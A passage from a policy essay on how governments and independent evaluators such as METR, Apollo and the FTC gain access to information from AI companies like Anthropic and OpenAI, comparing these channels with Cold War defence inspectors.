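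Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff are also restricted. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with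 assessors.

A rule that limits assessors to approved contacts may be a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but it makes it much harder to find out what a company doesn't want known, because a worried engineer cannot speak to an assessor without the employer hearing of it.

### Subpoenas and share sales

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand documents and testimony from a company without its consent. In October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that it had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported later that month that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. A company can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw such a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the agency has to go to court to enforce it. The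 agency generally keeps the material confidential unless it becomes part of a case.

This comes closer to an auditor's right to inspect a company's records than the voluntary channels do. But the agency is looking for violations of consumer law, such as a company telling customers that a safeguard works when its own records suggest otherwise, and a dangerous training run may involve no deception. Companies might also respond by promising less in public, leaving the agency fewer statements to check.

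Anthropic's plan to sell shares has given governments another source of information. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes an unusual ownership structure in which a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board and the founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. It also makes public financial information that once only a government auditor might have seen. Securities law makes a company liable for serious misstatements, so the figures are more reliable than those in a press release. But the cover of the filing states that the regulator has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

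A public company's filings must disclose what matters to investors. The company would have to report a flaw in a model that could drive away its largest customers, but it may not have to report one that endangers strangers without affecting the share price. A company can also avoid these disclosure duties by staying private.

### The old inspectors and the new channels

| Channel | What outsiders see | Who can refuse | Who can publish | What would show that it works as oversight |
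|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War auditors and factory inspectors | Costs, work in progress, finished equipment | The firm, by giving up the contract | The government, subject to secrecy | Officials rejected equipment or costs because of what inspectors found |
| Facility clearance | Owners, cleared staff, protection of secrets | The firm, by giving up classified work | The government | A review that reaches training and testing |
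| CAISI tests and the June 2026 order | How a model behaves shortly before release | The firm | The government, but some tests are classified | A release that changed against the firm's wishes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models before deployment | The firm | The institute, within its agreement with the firm | The same |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data, staff, scores of unreleased models | Anthropic, request by request | METR, after redactions | Unwelcome findings, with evidence that a government can check |
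| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, training records and tests | OpenAI, request by request | The assessors, after redactions | Findings from outside the scope that OpenAI first agreed |
| Federal Trade Commission subpoenas | Documents and testimony about a suspected violation | A court can limit the demand | The agency, mainly by bringing a case | A case built on safety failures that the company had hidden |
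| Stock-market filings | Finances, governance, risks to investors | The firm, by staying private | The firm, under legal duty | A safety problem disclosed before the press finds it |

In a Cold War factory, the same department employed the inspector and decided whether to pay. In AI, separate organizations do the inspecting and hold the power to act. METR's staff have seen how Anthropic's research is speeding up, but they cannot order anyone to slow down. The Commerce Department can stop an export within hours, but it may know little about a model until shortly before its release. A government could combine the evaluators' knowledge with its own power by receiving their unredacted reports in confidence, which is roughly what Byrne asks for.

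### Does expertise earn access?

Britain's institute is the best evidence that technical skill can give a government access that its spending does not. The institute tests leading models for a government that buys few of them, while a committee with Parliament's authority could not obtain a single report. Unlike a committee, which can offer developers only scrutiny, expert testers give them something useful in return, such as a warning about a weakness they had missed.

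Emerson's account of dependence explains why this could give evaluators some leverage. An AI company can't vouch convincingly for its own safety, so it needs somebody whom others believe, and few organisations have both the skill and the reputation. Evaluators also depend on AI companies. METR is funded by donations but, as it acknowledges, its work relies on access and free model use that the companies supply. Companies can also turn to other evaluators. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to act as an evaluator, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

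METR's expertise does not explain when its position improved, because it was already reviewing Anthropic's reports under terms that let the company block publication. The improvement came only after the Hugging Face attack, a public commitment by Dario Amodei in September, and a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. Skill seems to have made METR eligible, and public and political pressure then persuaded the companies to give it more access. Confidentiality may matter as much as skill, since a company risks less by sharing information with an institute that keeps it private than with a parliamentary committee. Byrne's second request offers that confidentiality, so Anthropic's answer should help show whether the company cares more about confidentiality or skill.

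If expertise earns access, a state could buy that expertise for less than it would cost to become an important customer. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). That averages at least $200 million a year each, or at least twice the yearly value of the Pentagon's July 2025 agreement. A government that spent as much on its own testers would still bring Anthropic negligible revenue, but it might have several hundred people who understood the models.

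### Does access last only while it is useful?

Sceptics expect a company to end voluntary access once it becomes inconvenient, and the terms allow this. OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months. Altman promised the same access as an employee, but within two months this had become a set of narrow assignments. Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions but withheld most of the evidence, which was the part that might have hurt it commercially.

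A duty that rests on an executive order can be less durable than a voluntary arrangement that both sides want to keep. The compulsory reporting duty of 2023 ended when the president who created it left office, but the voluntary testing begun under the same administration continued. Anthropic also kept testing models with the US government while suing the Pentagon.

Continued access alone cannot test the claim, because a believer could always reply that Anthropic must still have found the testing useful. A fairer test is whether access survives a finding that the company dislikes. METR's November report was only a mild test, because Anthropic broadly agreed with its conclusions and Amodei had warned about the same acceleration two months earlier.

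Some evaluators have tried to make it harder for a firm to withdraw access quietly. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. The public then learns of a refusal even if the evidence stays private. That may embarrass a company that has advertised its openness, but it does not oblige OpenAI to renew anything. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not yet settled its terms.
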